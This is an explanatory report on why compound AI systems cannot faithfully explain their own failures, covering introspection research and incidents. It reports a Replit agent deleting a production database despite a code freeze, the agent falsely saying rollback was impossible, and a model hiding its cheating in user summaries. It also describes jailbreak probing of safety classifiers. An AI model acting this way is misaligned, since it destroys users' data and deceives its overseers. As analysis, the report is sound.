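# Why compound AI systems cannot explain their own failures

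## What a compound AI system is and what a faithful account of it requires

A compound AI system is a product that answers through several interacting parts, such as language models, filters, search tools and ordinary code. The term comes from a 2024 post on the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research blog, in which Matei Zaharia and colleagues described a shift from single models towards such systems. In *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025) keep the Berkeley definition, "systems that tackle AI tasks using multiple interacting components", and note that researchers often use the term interchangeably with "multi-agent system" and "language model pipeline". In the IBM explainer *What are compound AI systems?*, Stryker gives ChatGPT and customer-support bots as examples.

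When one of these systems gets something wrong, the user usually puts the question "why?" to the part that writes the replies. How well that part can answer depends on what reached it, and Lee and colleagues supply a notation that makes this exact. They draw the system as a graph in which each component is a node and arrows show whose output goes where. Component *i* then computes

Yᵢ = fᵢ(Xᵢ; Θᵢ)

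where Yᵢ is its output, Xᵢ its input and Θᵢ its own settings, both numerical (a model's weights, the numbers that training fixes) and textual (its prompt). The input Xᵢ consists of the outputs of those components that have an active arrow into *i*, joined end to end. An arrow can be active for one request and inactive for the next, so even the list of parts that contributed to an answer changes from question to question. Lee and colleagues wrote the formula to help engineers tune such systems, but it also sets a limit on explanation. A component cannot report an event that left no mark on its input or its settings, except by luck.

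*From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) uses a coarser formula, f(L, C, D), where L is the set of language models, C the other components and D the design that connects them. D matters when assigning blame because a system can fail through its design even when everything in L and C works as intended.

### How engineers build an assistant in 2026

Before any model reads a message, a router may choose which model gets it. In ChatGPT, the Instant setting can pass a request to a slower model called Thinking, and OpenAI warns on its help page for GPT-5.5 that the user may see no thinking trace when the reasoning is brief. OpenAI (2025) also described a router that sends sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to reasoning models. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that this happens message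 by message and that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked. An assistant can do that reliably if someone has arranged for it to receive that information. The model can also depend on the user's subscription. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) for October, Plus subscribers get GPT-6 Sol in ordinary chats and free users get GPT-6 Luna, so two people who type the same sentence may be talking to different models.

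The router works alongside classifiers, which are small models that label requests or answers, for example as risky, and can trigger a block or a switch to another model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes such a switch between its Claude models, called a fallback, in which the system hands a flagged request from Fable 5 to the less capable Opus 5. The classifiers also check memory, files and web search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, so something the user didn't write can trigger a switch. Claude's apps show a notice after a switch and label the reply with the model that wrote it.

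However, the replacement model may receive only part of the first model's work, or none of it. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* describes what happens when a classifier stops an answer partway through. If the answer was streaming to the user, the second model receives the text written so far but not the reasoning behind it. Otherwise, it receives neither.

The model that answers reads more than the user's message. It first reads the system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator writes and the user usually does not see. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of three models, OpenAI puts the rules on when the model must ask for confirmation before acting on a computer into the system prompt, partly so that it can change them quickly. An operator can thus alter an assistant's behavior in an afternoon without changing the model.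 In retrieval, a search component finds passages in a collection of documents, and the system adds them to the model's input. Tools let the model query a database or run code, and the system adds the results to the input too.

Some interventions bypass the text. For two of the three GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI runs classifiers on the activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it writes. If the activations suggest that the model is about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the reply while a separate check determines whether to block it. These classifiers only read the activations. Engineers can also change a model's behavior by adding a steering vector, in effect a list of numbers, to its activations. The model can then behave differently on exactly the same input text, and the cause can't be found in that text.

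After the model has written its answer, an output filter may block the text or cut some of it. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that connects all these parts. It builds the model's prompt, runs its tools and manages its history. According to Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* (2026), a model by itself can only generate text, and the harness turns that text into action. The harness also determines how much of the conversation's history the model can read, which matters a good deal when a user asks about that history.

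The last item is the trace, the stored record of what each component received, did and returned for one request. It can contain information that the answer does not. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when independent testers ran Claude Fable 5 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the software recorded each switch to another model in a separate log event and left the answer text unmarked. Testers had to search the logs to find out which model they were grading.

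### A refund question, part by part

An invented example shows how these pieces can produce a failure that none of them can describe. A customer of an online shop asks its assistant, "Can I get a refund on the refurbished headphones I bought?" The shop allows 30 days for most returns and 14 days for refurbished goods, and it lists the two rules on separate pages. Its assistant has a common structure, which the software blogger thesephist divides into three subtasks: rewriting the user's question for the search engine, retrieving documents, and generating an answer from the original question and those documents. The shop has sensibly added an output filter that deletes any sentence the retrieved page does not support, which keeps the assistant from inventing policies.

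The rewriter shortens the question and drops the word "refurbished". The search then returns the general page, which best matches the shortened question. The model summarizes that page correctly and, because the customer's original wording is in its input, adds a warning that refurbished items may have different terms. The general page contains nothing about refurbished items, so the filter deletes the warning. The customer reads that the limit is 30 days, sends the headphones back on day 20, and the shop refuses the refund.

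| Part | What it received | What it returned | What it did not receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query rewriter | The customer's question | "headphones refund" | The shop's policy pages |
| Retrieval | "headphones refund" | The general refund page (30 days) | The word "refurbished" |
| Model | The customer's question; the general page | A sentence on the 30 days; a warning about refurbished items | The rewritten query; the 14-day page |
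| Output filter | The model's two sentences; the general page | The sentence on the 30 days | The customer's question; the 14-day page |
| Model, asked "Why were you wrong?" | The customer's messages; the one-sentence answer | An explanation | The rewritten query; the general page; its own deleted warning; the filter's rule |

The last row assumes that the harness keeps only the messages the customer could see, which is one simple way to manage a history. The model is then given a question about refurbished headphones, an answer that doesn't mention refurbished items, and a complaint. It might naturally reply, "I'm sorry, I overlooked that your headphones were refurbished." That reply fits the conversation the model was given, but it is false because the model had mentioned refurbished items and the filter removed the mention.

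The model can only guess because different faults can give it the same input. Suppose the search had found the right page and the model had misread it, or the 14-day page had been missing from the collection. Either fault could have produced the same one-sentence answer and the same complaint. The model's input would then be identical in these two cases and the actual one. By the formula of Lee and colleagues, identical input and settings give the same explanation, or the same spread of explanations if the model picks its words partly at random. One of those explanations may name the true cause, but nothing available to the model can make it more likely to pick that one. A more capable model would have the same problem. The shop could easily change this by having the harness include the trace when a customer asks what went wrong.

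### The arithmetic of several parts

Suppose a system has four parts that each work correctly on 97% of requests and fail independently of one another, and its answer is right only if all four work. The system is then right 0.97⁴ ≈ 88.5% of the time. With ten such parts, it is right about 74% of the time. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, calculates in the same way that an agent with a 75% success rate will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

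Under the same assumptions, the system fails on 11.5% of requests and the model on 3%, so the model is at fault in roughly 26% of the failures. An assistant that answered every complaint with "I made a mistake", meaning the model, would be wrong about three times in four. Pandruju (2026) reaches a similar view in *AI Doesn't Break Where You Think*, based on building such systems at Amazon Web Services. Pandruju writes that when retrieval returns outdated data or a tool fails silently, the model still produces an answer, and users take the result for a hallucination, a fluent falsehood the model made up. The article is an opinion piece and gives no counts, so its claim that most failures lie outside the model rests on Pandruju's experience, while the same claim here rests on the assumption that all parts are equally reliable.

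Independence is the weaker assumption. If it held, about 95% of failures would involve exactly one faulty part, and looking for the broken component would nearly always succeed. In the refund example, the filter's deletion depended on the search's error. If the search had returned the right page, the model would have written a different answer and the filter would have left it alone. The multiplication also doesn't account for parts making up for each other's faults, as the model's warning would have done if the customer had read it.

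### Faithful, plausible, sorry

A faithful account of a failure names the causes that produced it, so that changing them would have changed the outcome. In the refund case, the account would be roughly that the rewriter dropped "refurbished", so the search returned the general page, and the filter removed the warning because that page did not support it. An engineer with access to the system can test each clause. Restoring the word and rerunning the request should lead the search to the 14-day page. If the word stays out but the filter is off, the customer at least gets the warning. If the only change is a stronger model, the customer still sees the 30-day figure.

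Research on single models has long distinguished faithful explanations from plausible ones. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome, because the judge acts on it.

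Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgment has no place in measuring faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Human raters measure plausibility instead. By that argument, a customer's finding "I overlooked it" plausible is no evidence that the explanation is faithful. In one family of tests they describe, researchers erase the parts of the input that an explanation calls important and check whether the decision changes. Such tests are hard to interpret inside a single model, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem, with different methods giving different results across tasks and models. Compound systems are easier to test in this way because much of what passes between components is text that engineers can store,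 edit and replay. They can therefore test an account of the connections even where the inside of a component stays opaque.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation will ever be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies, so they call for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. "The search returned the wrong page" is a partly faithful account of the refund. It identifies a real cause and would help an engineer find roughly the right place to look, but it leaves out why the search went wrong and why the warning vanished.

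Unlike an explanation, an apology expresses regret and accepts responsibility, and it need not make any claim about causes. The shop may well owe the customer an apology, along with the money, whichever component was at fault. But an apology that does claim a cause, as in "I'm sorry, I overlooked that", can mislead because the regret lends credibility to a diagnosis that nobody has checked.

### Four obstacles

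The component that the user asks for an explanation may lack the information to give one. This is the refund assistant's only problem, and to fix it, somebody has to route the record to that component.

Having the relevant information is not enough if a model reports its own workings unreliably. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human preferences may conflict with faithful self-explanation, and that most evaluations check only whether an explanation is plausible. The UK's AI Security Institute found more recent evidence of unreliable reporting, which OpenAI summarizes in the GPT-5.6 system card. The institute gave GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, machine-learning tasks with instructions to aim for impossibly good scores. When the model cheated, it often downplayed or omitted this in its summary for the user, even though it had described the strategy as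 cheating in its reasoning. The model's input contained everything it needed to report the cheating accurately. The institute could detect the discrepancy only because it could compare the summary with the reasoning, which users typically don't have.

A failure may also come from an interaction between parts rather than from any single part. The shop's filter applied a reasonable rule correctly, but it checked the answer against the same wrong page that had caused the problem, so it removed the one sentence that could have exposed the mistake. thesephist reports from practice that one often cannot attribute a failure to a bad prompt or a bad model, because improving either might fix it. In the same essay, thesephist finds failures easier to locate by subtask, as in "the search engine clearly didn't return the right document". The seriousness of this obstacle may therefore depend on where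 engineers draw the boundaries between parts.

Finally, someone may know the relevant facts and not disclose them, sometimes for a good reason. OpenAI states that the safeguards chapter of its system card is a public summary of an internal report, and that it held back details that could help attackers. Anthropic does not publish, model by model, where its default fallback routing sends a refused request, although each response names the model that produced it. The reason can also be commercial or legal, or it may just be that nobody asked the right person, such as an engineer at the shop who could have known for months that the rewriter drops adjectives.

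### Who could give the account

Six candidates could explain the refund failure, each using very different information. The assistant has the conversation and whatever else the harness supplies.

The trace contains the rewritten query and the deleted warning if the developers chose to log them. Even then, somebody has to notice one missing word among many unremarkable lines. The trace may also omit the facts that matter most to the customer. Anthropic's testing guide distinguishes the transcript from the outcome with the example of an agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked." To find out whether the reservation exists, somebody has to check the airline's database.

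A second model could read the trace and identify the step that failed. This is quick and cheap, but the verdict is also a model's output and needs checking. The developer can check it by changing one part and rerunning the request, but also has the most to lose from an embarrassing answer. Outside investigators have less at stake and depend on the access that the company grants or the law gives them. A court can demand documents and testimony, and it can order the shop to pay without finding out which component dropped the word.

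The following sections cover a coding assistant's deletion of a database, a hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5, a decline in Claude Code with three causes, General Motors' ignition switch, a fatal crash of an Uber test car, an image-captioning pipeline, automated failure attribution, two security-test incidents from July 2026, and Air Canada's chatbot together with European law.

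## Assistants asked to explain themselves: the Replit database deletion and experiments on self-report

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin spent more than a week building an application with an AI coding agent from Replit, a company whose tools let people make software by describing it in chat. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, and posted about the project daily. On July 18 he wrote on X that the agent had deleted the production database, which stored the live data. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 on companies. The project was under a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, which Lemkin had reinforced with eleven warnings in capital letters.

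Lemkin asked the agent what had happened and posted its answers. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) quotes one in which the agent admits to the deletion "without permission during an active code and action freeze" and gives the command it ran, `npm run db:push`. Tom's Hardware quotes another, in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". The agent also told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature could not restore a database and that it had destroyed every version. That was false. Lemkin soon reported that the rollback had worked. (Fortune (2025) writes that he recovered the data manually, but his own post credits the rollback.)

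On July 20 Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that he also said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". He promised a refund and, according to NDTV, a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened". Two days after Lemkin's post, the company did not claim to have the whole explanation, although its agent had been offering one from the start.

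Some of the agent's statements are much easier to check than others. Masad confirmed the deletion, and an engineer with Replit's logs could look up the command. Nobody can check the claim of panic in the logs or test it by rerunning the session, yet SaaStr's account of the incident repeats it as part of the cause, saying the AI "panicked" after its database queries came back empty and then ran destructive commands. The role of the empty queries can at least be tested, because Replit could rerun the session with queries that return data and see whether the agent still issues the command.

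SaaStr and Masad both emphasized a cause outside the agent. Development and live data shared one database, so the agent could reach the live data while it was experimenting. Replit began separating the two within days, and its current documentation states that the agent cannot modify the production database. The code freeze was also weak because it existed as text in a conversation, and SaaStr writes that Replit's architecture offered no way to enforce it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that the agent broke another freeze on July 20, seconds after Lemkin had complained that freezes could not be enforced. When an agent writes "This was a catastrophic failure on my part", as Fortune quotes it, it directs attention away from the missing barrier, which is the part Replit could fix.

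The way Lemkin asked may have made this worse. Goedecke notes in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin even asked the agent to write a grovelling letter of apology to Replit's support team. Asking for an apology more or less settles who is to blame before the agent answers.

The false statement about the rollback could have done the most damage, since it nearly persuaded SaaStr that the data was gone for good. Lemkin called it a lie, but Masad's remark about the documentation suggests that the agent had no information about the feature and answered anyway. The Stack found that Replit's public quick-start guide already said that a rollback covers database changes, but apparently nobody had arranged for the agent to read it. Masad announced a fix that forces the agent to search Replit's documentation.

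### A failed download that became a fact about a website

A less dramatic case from October 2026 has the same structure. Rob Tow, who maintains an online archive of essays and inventions, asked ChatGPT to examine 187 of its documents and suggest questions that might interest visitors. ChatGPT read some of the pages and said others were inaccessible. *An Epistemic Failure* (Tow, 2026) describes how ChatGPT then speculated about blocked crawlers and server restrictions, and began to shape its editorial advice around documents it had not opened.

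Tow had Claude request all 187 pages over the public web. Every request succeeded, and every page matched the text in the archive. Tow's server blocks some crawlers, but it blocks them from every page and admits the ones OpenAI uses, so blocking cannot explain why ChatGPT failed on two documents and read others from the same server. The audit came after ChatGPT's attempts, so it doesn't completely rule out a brief outage. However, after repeated challenges, ChatGPT found one of the "inaccessible" documents by another route within its own search tools, which makes a fault on OpenAI's side much more likely. Tow never learned what the fault was because the retrieval system doesn't expose enough diagnostics.

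Tow also recounts a report that the operator of another website filed with OpenAI that month. OpenAI's retrieval tool could read one of the operator's pages, but not the same page with a tracking parameter added to its address, even though both addresses returned identical text to a direct request. The operator had the server's logs but declined to name a cause, because someone at the website's end might not be able to tell whether the problem was OpenAI's cache (its store of saved copies) or a request that failed on the way. ChatGPT had less evidence when it talked to Tow, but it offered several causes.

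### Where such explanations come from

A model answers from the text in its input and what it learned in training, and often neither describes the product it is running in. Training ends before the company ships its next feature, and after a failed download the harness may put only an error message in the input. A blocked crawler, a dead server or a fault in the retrieval tool could equally well explain that message. The web has far more text about blocked crawlers than about the internals of OpenAI's cache, so it isn't surprising that the model blames a blocked crawler. This account is an inference from ChatGPT's behavior, though Masad's statement gives it some support in Replit's case.

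The agent's "panic" probably has a similar origin. People who have broken something at work often write that they panicked. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that training data include many demonstrations of introspection, which a model can imitate without examining anything inside itself.

Temperature is a cleaner example because researchers know the right answer. This setting determines how much chance enters the choice of each word, and ordinary code applies it after the model has calculated its probabilities. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), Comsa and Shanahan (2025) found a model that could correctly identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. Song and colleagues (2025) then showed that the model's report followed the style of the sentence rather than the actual setting. A different model given the same prompt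 and sentence could also infer the temperature, and the first model was no more accurate.

### Planting a cause and asking about it

A model has one source of information that outsiders usually lack, its own activations. Conversation alone can't show whether the model can report on them, because a real report and an invented one may read the same. Researchers therefore plant a known cause inside the model and ask the model about it.

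In a November 2026 test described in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues had models read nine short numbered sentences. While a model read them, the researchers added a vector to its activations at the words of one sentence, without changing the text. They then asked the model which sentence had been altered. OLMo 3 32B, an open model, chose correctly 89.6% of the time, against 11.1% for guessing. Accuracy depended on the settings, and fell to 37.7% when the researchers injected the vector six layers deeper in the network.

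Rubin and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the altered sentence from the model's activations, and it reached 99.1% accuracy. Early in the model's training, after 8.4 billion tokens (fragments of words), the probe already scored 98.3%, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. The probe scored 37.2% even on the untrained network, whose weights were random. Detecting an injected vector evidently takes very little self-examination. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model can answer correctly in this test without having wider access to its own computation. The early-training results also show that a model can contain information it doesn't report.

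Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, introduced a more demanding version called concept injection. It works as follows:

1. Lindsey asks the model to talk about a word, such as "dust", records its activations, and subtracts the average activations for other words. The difference is a vector that represents the concept.
2. The model then reads a prompt explaining that researchers may inject "thoughts" into its network. On some trials Lindsey adds the concept vector to its activations at this point.
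3. The prompt asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.
4. An answer counts as a success only if it is coherent, reports an injection, names the right concept, and reports the injection before mentioning the word. The last condition excludes a model that notices the word in its own output and works backwards.

With the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. To check whether the vectors simply push the model towards "yes", Lindsey also injected them while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. This is decent evidence that some of the reports depended on the model's internal state.

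The failures matter more to someone who wants an explanation from an assistant. In one trial with the vector for "ocean", the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injected vector had plainly shaped the answer that denied it. The model did much worse when Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment. Just 2 of 50 answers then suggested awareness of the injected concept. A customer asking "why did you do that?" is closer to this situation than to the one where the experiment was explained. Opus 4.1 is also several generations old, so the 20% figure is not an estimate for today's assistants.

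Later work with open models reproduced the effect and found that training partly suppresses it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Gemma3-27B detected 10.8% of injections in one setting. The researchers then removed the direction in its activations associated with refusing requests, on the theory that models learn in training to deny having thoughts. Detection rose to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The rate at which the model both detected the injection and named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that in other open models, the scores a model assigned to possible answers reflected the injection even though the answer it gave denied it, so a developer who reads those scores may learn more than a user who reads the reply.

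It is less clear what the models are detecting. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "something about my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model detected. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept and nobody altered its activations. Four open models frequently classified these trials as injections, even when the instructions told them to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence of general anomaly detection. The models' inability to reliably tell the two apart is a serious weakness for compound systems, because a user who suspects a hidden change, such as the safeguard in Claude Fable 5 that the next section describes, wants to know whether the cause was in the text or somewhere the user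 can't see.

All of these experiments also use strong, artificial disturbances. The vector in the main experiment by Rubin and colleagues was four times as long as a typical activation. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested eight open models of up to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara warns that a model's reports of an imposed disturbance are only indirect evidence about whether it can report its ordinary computation, and that the results do not estimate what frontier systems can do. The tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol left its cheating out of its summaries are more direct evidence about frontier systems.

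### Reasons that leave out the reason

In an older experiment, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples in which the right answer always came first. The models picked up the pattern and favored the first option, but their step-by-step explanations gave other reasons for the choice. The pattern was in the text the models had just read, so missing information cannot have been the problem.

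In 2025 Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. The researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, the models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. Researchers can run this test without seeing inside the model. If its answer changes when the hint appears, the hint influenced it, and an explanation that doesn't mention the hint has left out a cause.

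These results also mean that a developer can't rule out an influence on an answer just because the stored chain of thought doesn't mention it. The chain can still reveal a great deal, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Models that report better

Language models do seem to have some self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations, then trained a second model to predict the first from records of its behavior. The first model predicted itself more accurately than the second did, which suggests that it used information the records did not contain. Singh and colleagues accept this advantage but note that the model may have run through the hypothetical situation and reported the result, which would not require it to represent its own states. For most practical purposes the mechanism doesn't matter, because an assistant that can correctly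 predict "I would have answered differently if the page had mentioned refurbished goods" is useful either way.

*Agentic Large Language Models* also describes an experiment in which Song and colleagues found no such advantage. They asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assign to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

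Whether self-report improves with general capability is uncertain. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, did best overall, but among the other models performance did not track capability closely. Training seems to matter at least as much. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that the version of Gemma without chat training reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Another open model could tell injected trials from normal ones only after a stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers. Adding a single trained vector also raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts absent from the training, without increasing false alarms. If such a small change has such a large effect, ordinary models' low scores probably understate what they could report.

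Training can also target explanations directly. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain which features of an input had influenced their answers. They found the correct explanations by changing the inputs and recording the effect on the answers, so the training rewarded something close to a faithful account in the sense used here. Surprisingly, when the training explanations described an earlier version of the model's behavior, the trained model often explained its current behavior more faithfully than the earlier behavior. Its explanations even tracked changes that other training made to its behavior at the same time. This worked only while the training explanations stayed sufficiently correlated with the model's current behavior.

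However, a model can score well after such training without using the internal signal it is supposed to report. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning can teach a model to give correct reports based on some other cue that correlates with the signal. When the researchers altered the signal during training, the reports came to depend on it more. Developers who want self-reports that depend on the signal should therefore test them by changing the supposed cause and checking whether the reports change too.

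Telling a model about its surroundings takes less work than any of this. After the deletion, Replit gave its agent access to the documentation that explains rollbacks, though this does not make the agent any better at introspection.

### After the model has finished

Suppose a model could report every step of its own computation without error. In the refund example, it could report that it had read the general returns page and written a warning about refurbished headphones, but not that the filter had deleted the warning, because the filter ran after the model had finished. It also could not report what its temperature setting was, that a message had never reached the screen, or that a rollback feature existed if nobody had mentioned it to the model.

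When a filter deletes a sentence from an answer, the deletion can affect the model only on the next turn, when the harness feeds the shortened answer back as part of the conversation. One of Lindsey's experiments suggests that a model might occasionally detect something wrong at that point. Lindsey wrote the start of Opus 4.1's reply, including the out-of-place word "bread", and the model later described the word as an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, the model described the word as intentional. Deleting a whole sentence leaves fluent text behind, which gives the model much less to detect than a stray "bread". Even a model that detected a gap could not tell from the text whether a filter had removed something or the harness had trimmed the history. And if a fallback has since switched the conversation to a different model,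 the model answering the customer's question did not do the computation the question is about.

If the shop gave the model the record, the model would need no introspective ability. One line about the deleted sentence would be enough here, and models can sometimes work out from a whole trace which step failed.

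## Claude Fable 5: a safeguard hidden from users

Replit's agent lacked information about rollbacks because nobody had arranged to provide it. Anthropic withheld information from users deliberately in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that weakened some answers without notice. Anthropic had disclosed that the safeguard existed, but a user who got a poor answer could not tell whether the safeguard had caused it.

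Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. The *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's safety report on both, says that they have the same weights and that Fable 5 adds safeguards to make it fit for general release. The name "Fable 5" therefore refers to a compound system. In the launch post, Anthropic listed three areas that the new classifiers cover: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's output). Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests in these areas, and Anthropic promised to tell users every time this happened.

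The 319-page system card described a fourth area, "frontier LLM development", which the launch post left out. This means work on the most advanced language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. Willison (2026) quotes the original passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights to change a model's behavior. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

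That is 300 requests in a million, which is negligible for most users but may not have been for the affected organizations. If all of those requests came from 0.1% of organizations, and these sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened the responses to about 30% of their requests. The share would have been smaller if they sent more traffic than average. Anthropic's estimate doesn't separate correctly flagged requests from harmless ones flagged by mistake.

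Researchers protested within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes several of them, including Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist. Some objected that Anthropic was withholding its best model from AI research at all, and others that it was doing so secretly. Anthropic dropped the secrecy, saying that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category entirely.

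On June 12 Anthropic suspended both models for a different reason, to comply with US export controls, and restored them on July 1. The hidden version was therefore in general use for about three days at most, so outsiders had little time to measure its effect.

Anthropic revised the system card on June 11. The section on new safeguards now describes a classifier that triggers a visible fallback, and it no longer contains the 0.03% estimate or the list of methods. Anthropic also deleted a footnote on the alignment of models running under the earlier safeguards. The changelog records these changes. A later section on model welfare still mentions that the first version involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", but readers who want to know what kind of modification have to look in sources like Willison's blog.

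### What each mechanism leaves behind

Suppose an engineer asks Fable 5 how to divide a training run among 500 chips. The classifier flags the request, and the engineer gets a plan that works but wastes a third of the computing time. The engineer then asks why the plan is so slow. (The example is invented.)

If the system had modified the prompt, perhaps by adding an instruction to give only basic advice, the model could in principle report the instruction, because it would be in the model's input. The model might still not report it, since models often omit influences that are plainly in their prompts, and the instruction could also tell the model not to disclose it. If the harness stores only the visible conversation, the instruction might no longer be in the model's input when the engineer asks.

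A steering vector doesn't change the text the engineer wrote, so the model's only evidence of the vector would be in its own activations. In experiments, models detect even strong artificial vectors unreliably. The model would probably explain the plan as a sensible choice of simplicity over speed, and the engineer might well believe it.

Anthropic could see more than users could, at least during development. Its system card reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused "repeated reasoning failures" that looked like distress, so Anthropic began tracking distress through the model's behavior and probes of its internal state. The launched version caused no increase in measured distress over the unmodified model. These measurements can't show whether the model could detect the safeguard. Still, whatever made the safeguard less disruptive probably also removed a clue that a user or the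 model might have noticed.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and the altered model has no copy of the original weights to compare itself with. Someone who has both versions can give them the same request and compare their plans.

A log entry showing that the safeguard was active isn't enough to explain the slow plan, because Fable 5 might have given the same plan without it. To explain the plan faithfully, Anthropic would have to show that it improves when the safeguard is off. Anthropic could test this for all three methods by rerunning the request several times with the intervention switched off, since answers vary.

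With a fallback, a different model writes the plan. Opus 4.8 came out before Fable 5, so it can't have learned in training that it would replace that model, and it has no information about the switch unless the harness provides it. The user may not notice the switch either. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the day after the launch, was switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning preprint. Opus 4.8's work was good enough that the commenter would not have known about the switch without the notice.

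Anthropic's decision not to tell users was separate from its decision about how to limit the model. It could have shown a notice beside an answer it had weakened with a steering vector, and it could also have switched models without telling users.

A model can have information about a policy but no way to tell whether the policy affected a particular answer. During development, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 internal documents about the safeguard and asked for its view. Mythos 5 raised concerns, and it later preferred the fallback version. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes asking Fable 5 about the policy too, and notes that the articles Fable 5 found in a web search had probably influenced its opinion. Fable 5 criticized the policy at some length, including the position it summed up as "we can't tell you when, only that". It had learned about the safeguard from public coverage,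 and could not tell whether the safeguard was active in that conversation.

The system could easily have told the model by adding one line to each weakened conversation, but the model could then have told the user, which would have defeated the purpose of hiding the safeguard. Anthropic later used a similar notice to tell Opus 5 about the June suspension, which happened after the model's training data ended. The notice is in the Opus 5 system prompt, which Willison (2026) quotes.

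### Probing and false positives

Anthropic hid the safeguard because it wanted to release Fable 5 quickly. In the statement that Willison reproduces, the company argued that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. It argued that a hidden safeguard can have a narrower target and therefore very few false positives.

An attacker probes a safeguard by sending a prompt, seeing whether the system flags it, changing some words and trying again. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* cites boundary-point jailbreaking, a method from the UK's AI Security Institute that automates this process and has found general workarounds for Anthropic's classifiers. The attacker learns from every visible refusal that the last attempt failed. If the system instead returns a somewhat worse answer, the attacker has to judge its quality each time, which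 is slow and unreliable when the task is something like designing a training pipeline. Because attackers search for the limits of a visible safeguard, its designers make it block requests well beyond the material they want to protect, including harmless ones.

The threat was real. In the launch post, Anthropic reported that the institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 during brief testing, although an external bug bounty had produced none in more than 1,000 hours. Anthropic also told Goldman that users might see more false positives after the change, as one would expect from its own argument.

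One commenter on the essay doubted that a hidden safeguard would fool serious opponents. They expected a state-backed group to study the pattern for a few hours and then treat a weakened answer as a refusal. Another replied that this is hard for people who have never seen what the unrestricted model can do. The essay's author asked why, if hiding a safeguard makes it more effective, Anthropic used visible fallbacks for cybersecurity and biology, where misuse could do more damage.

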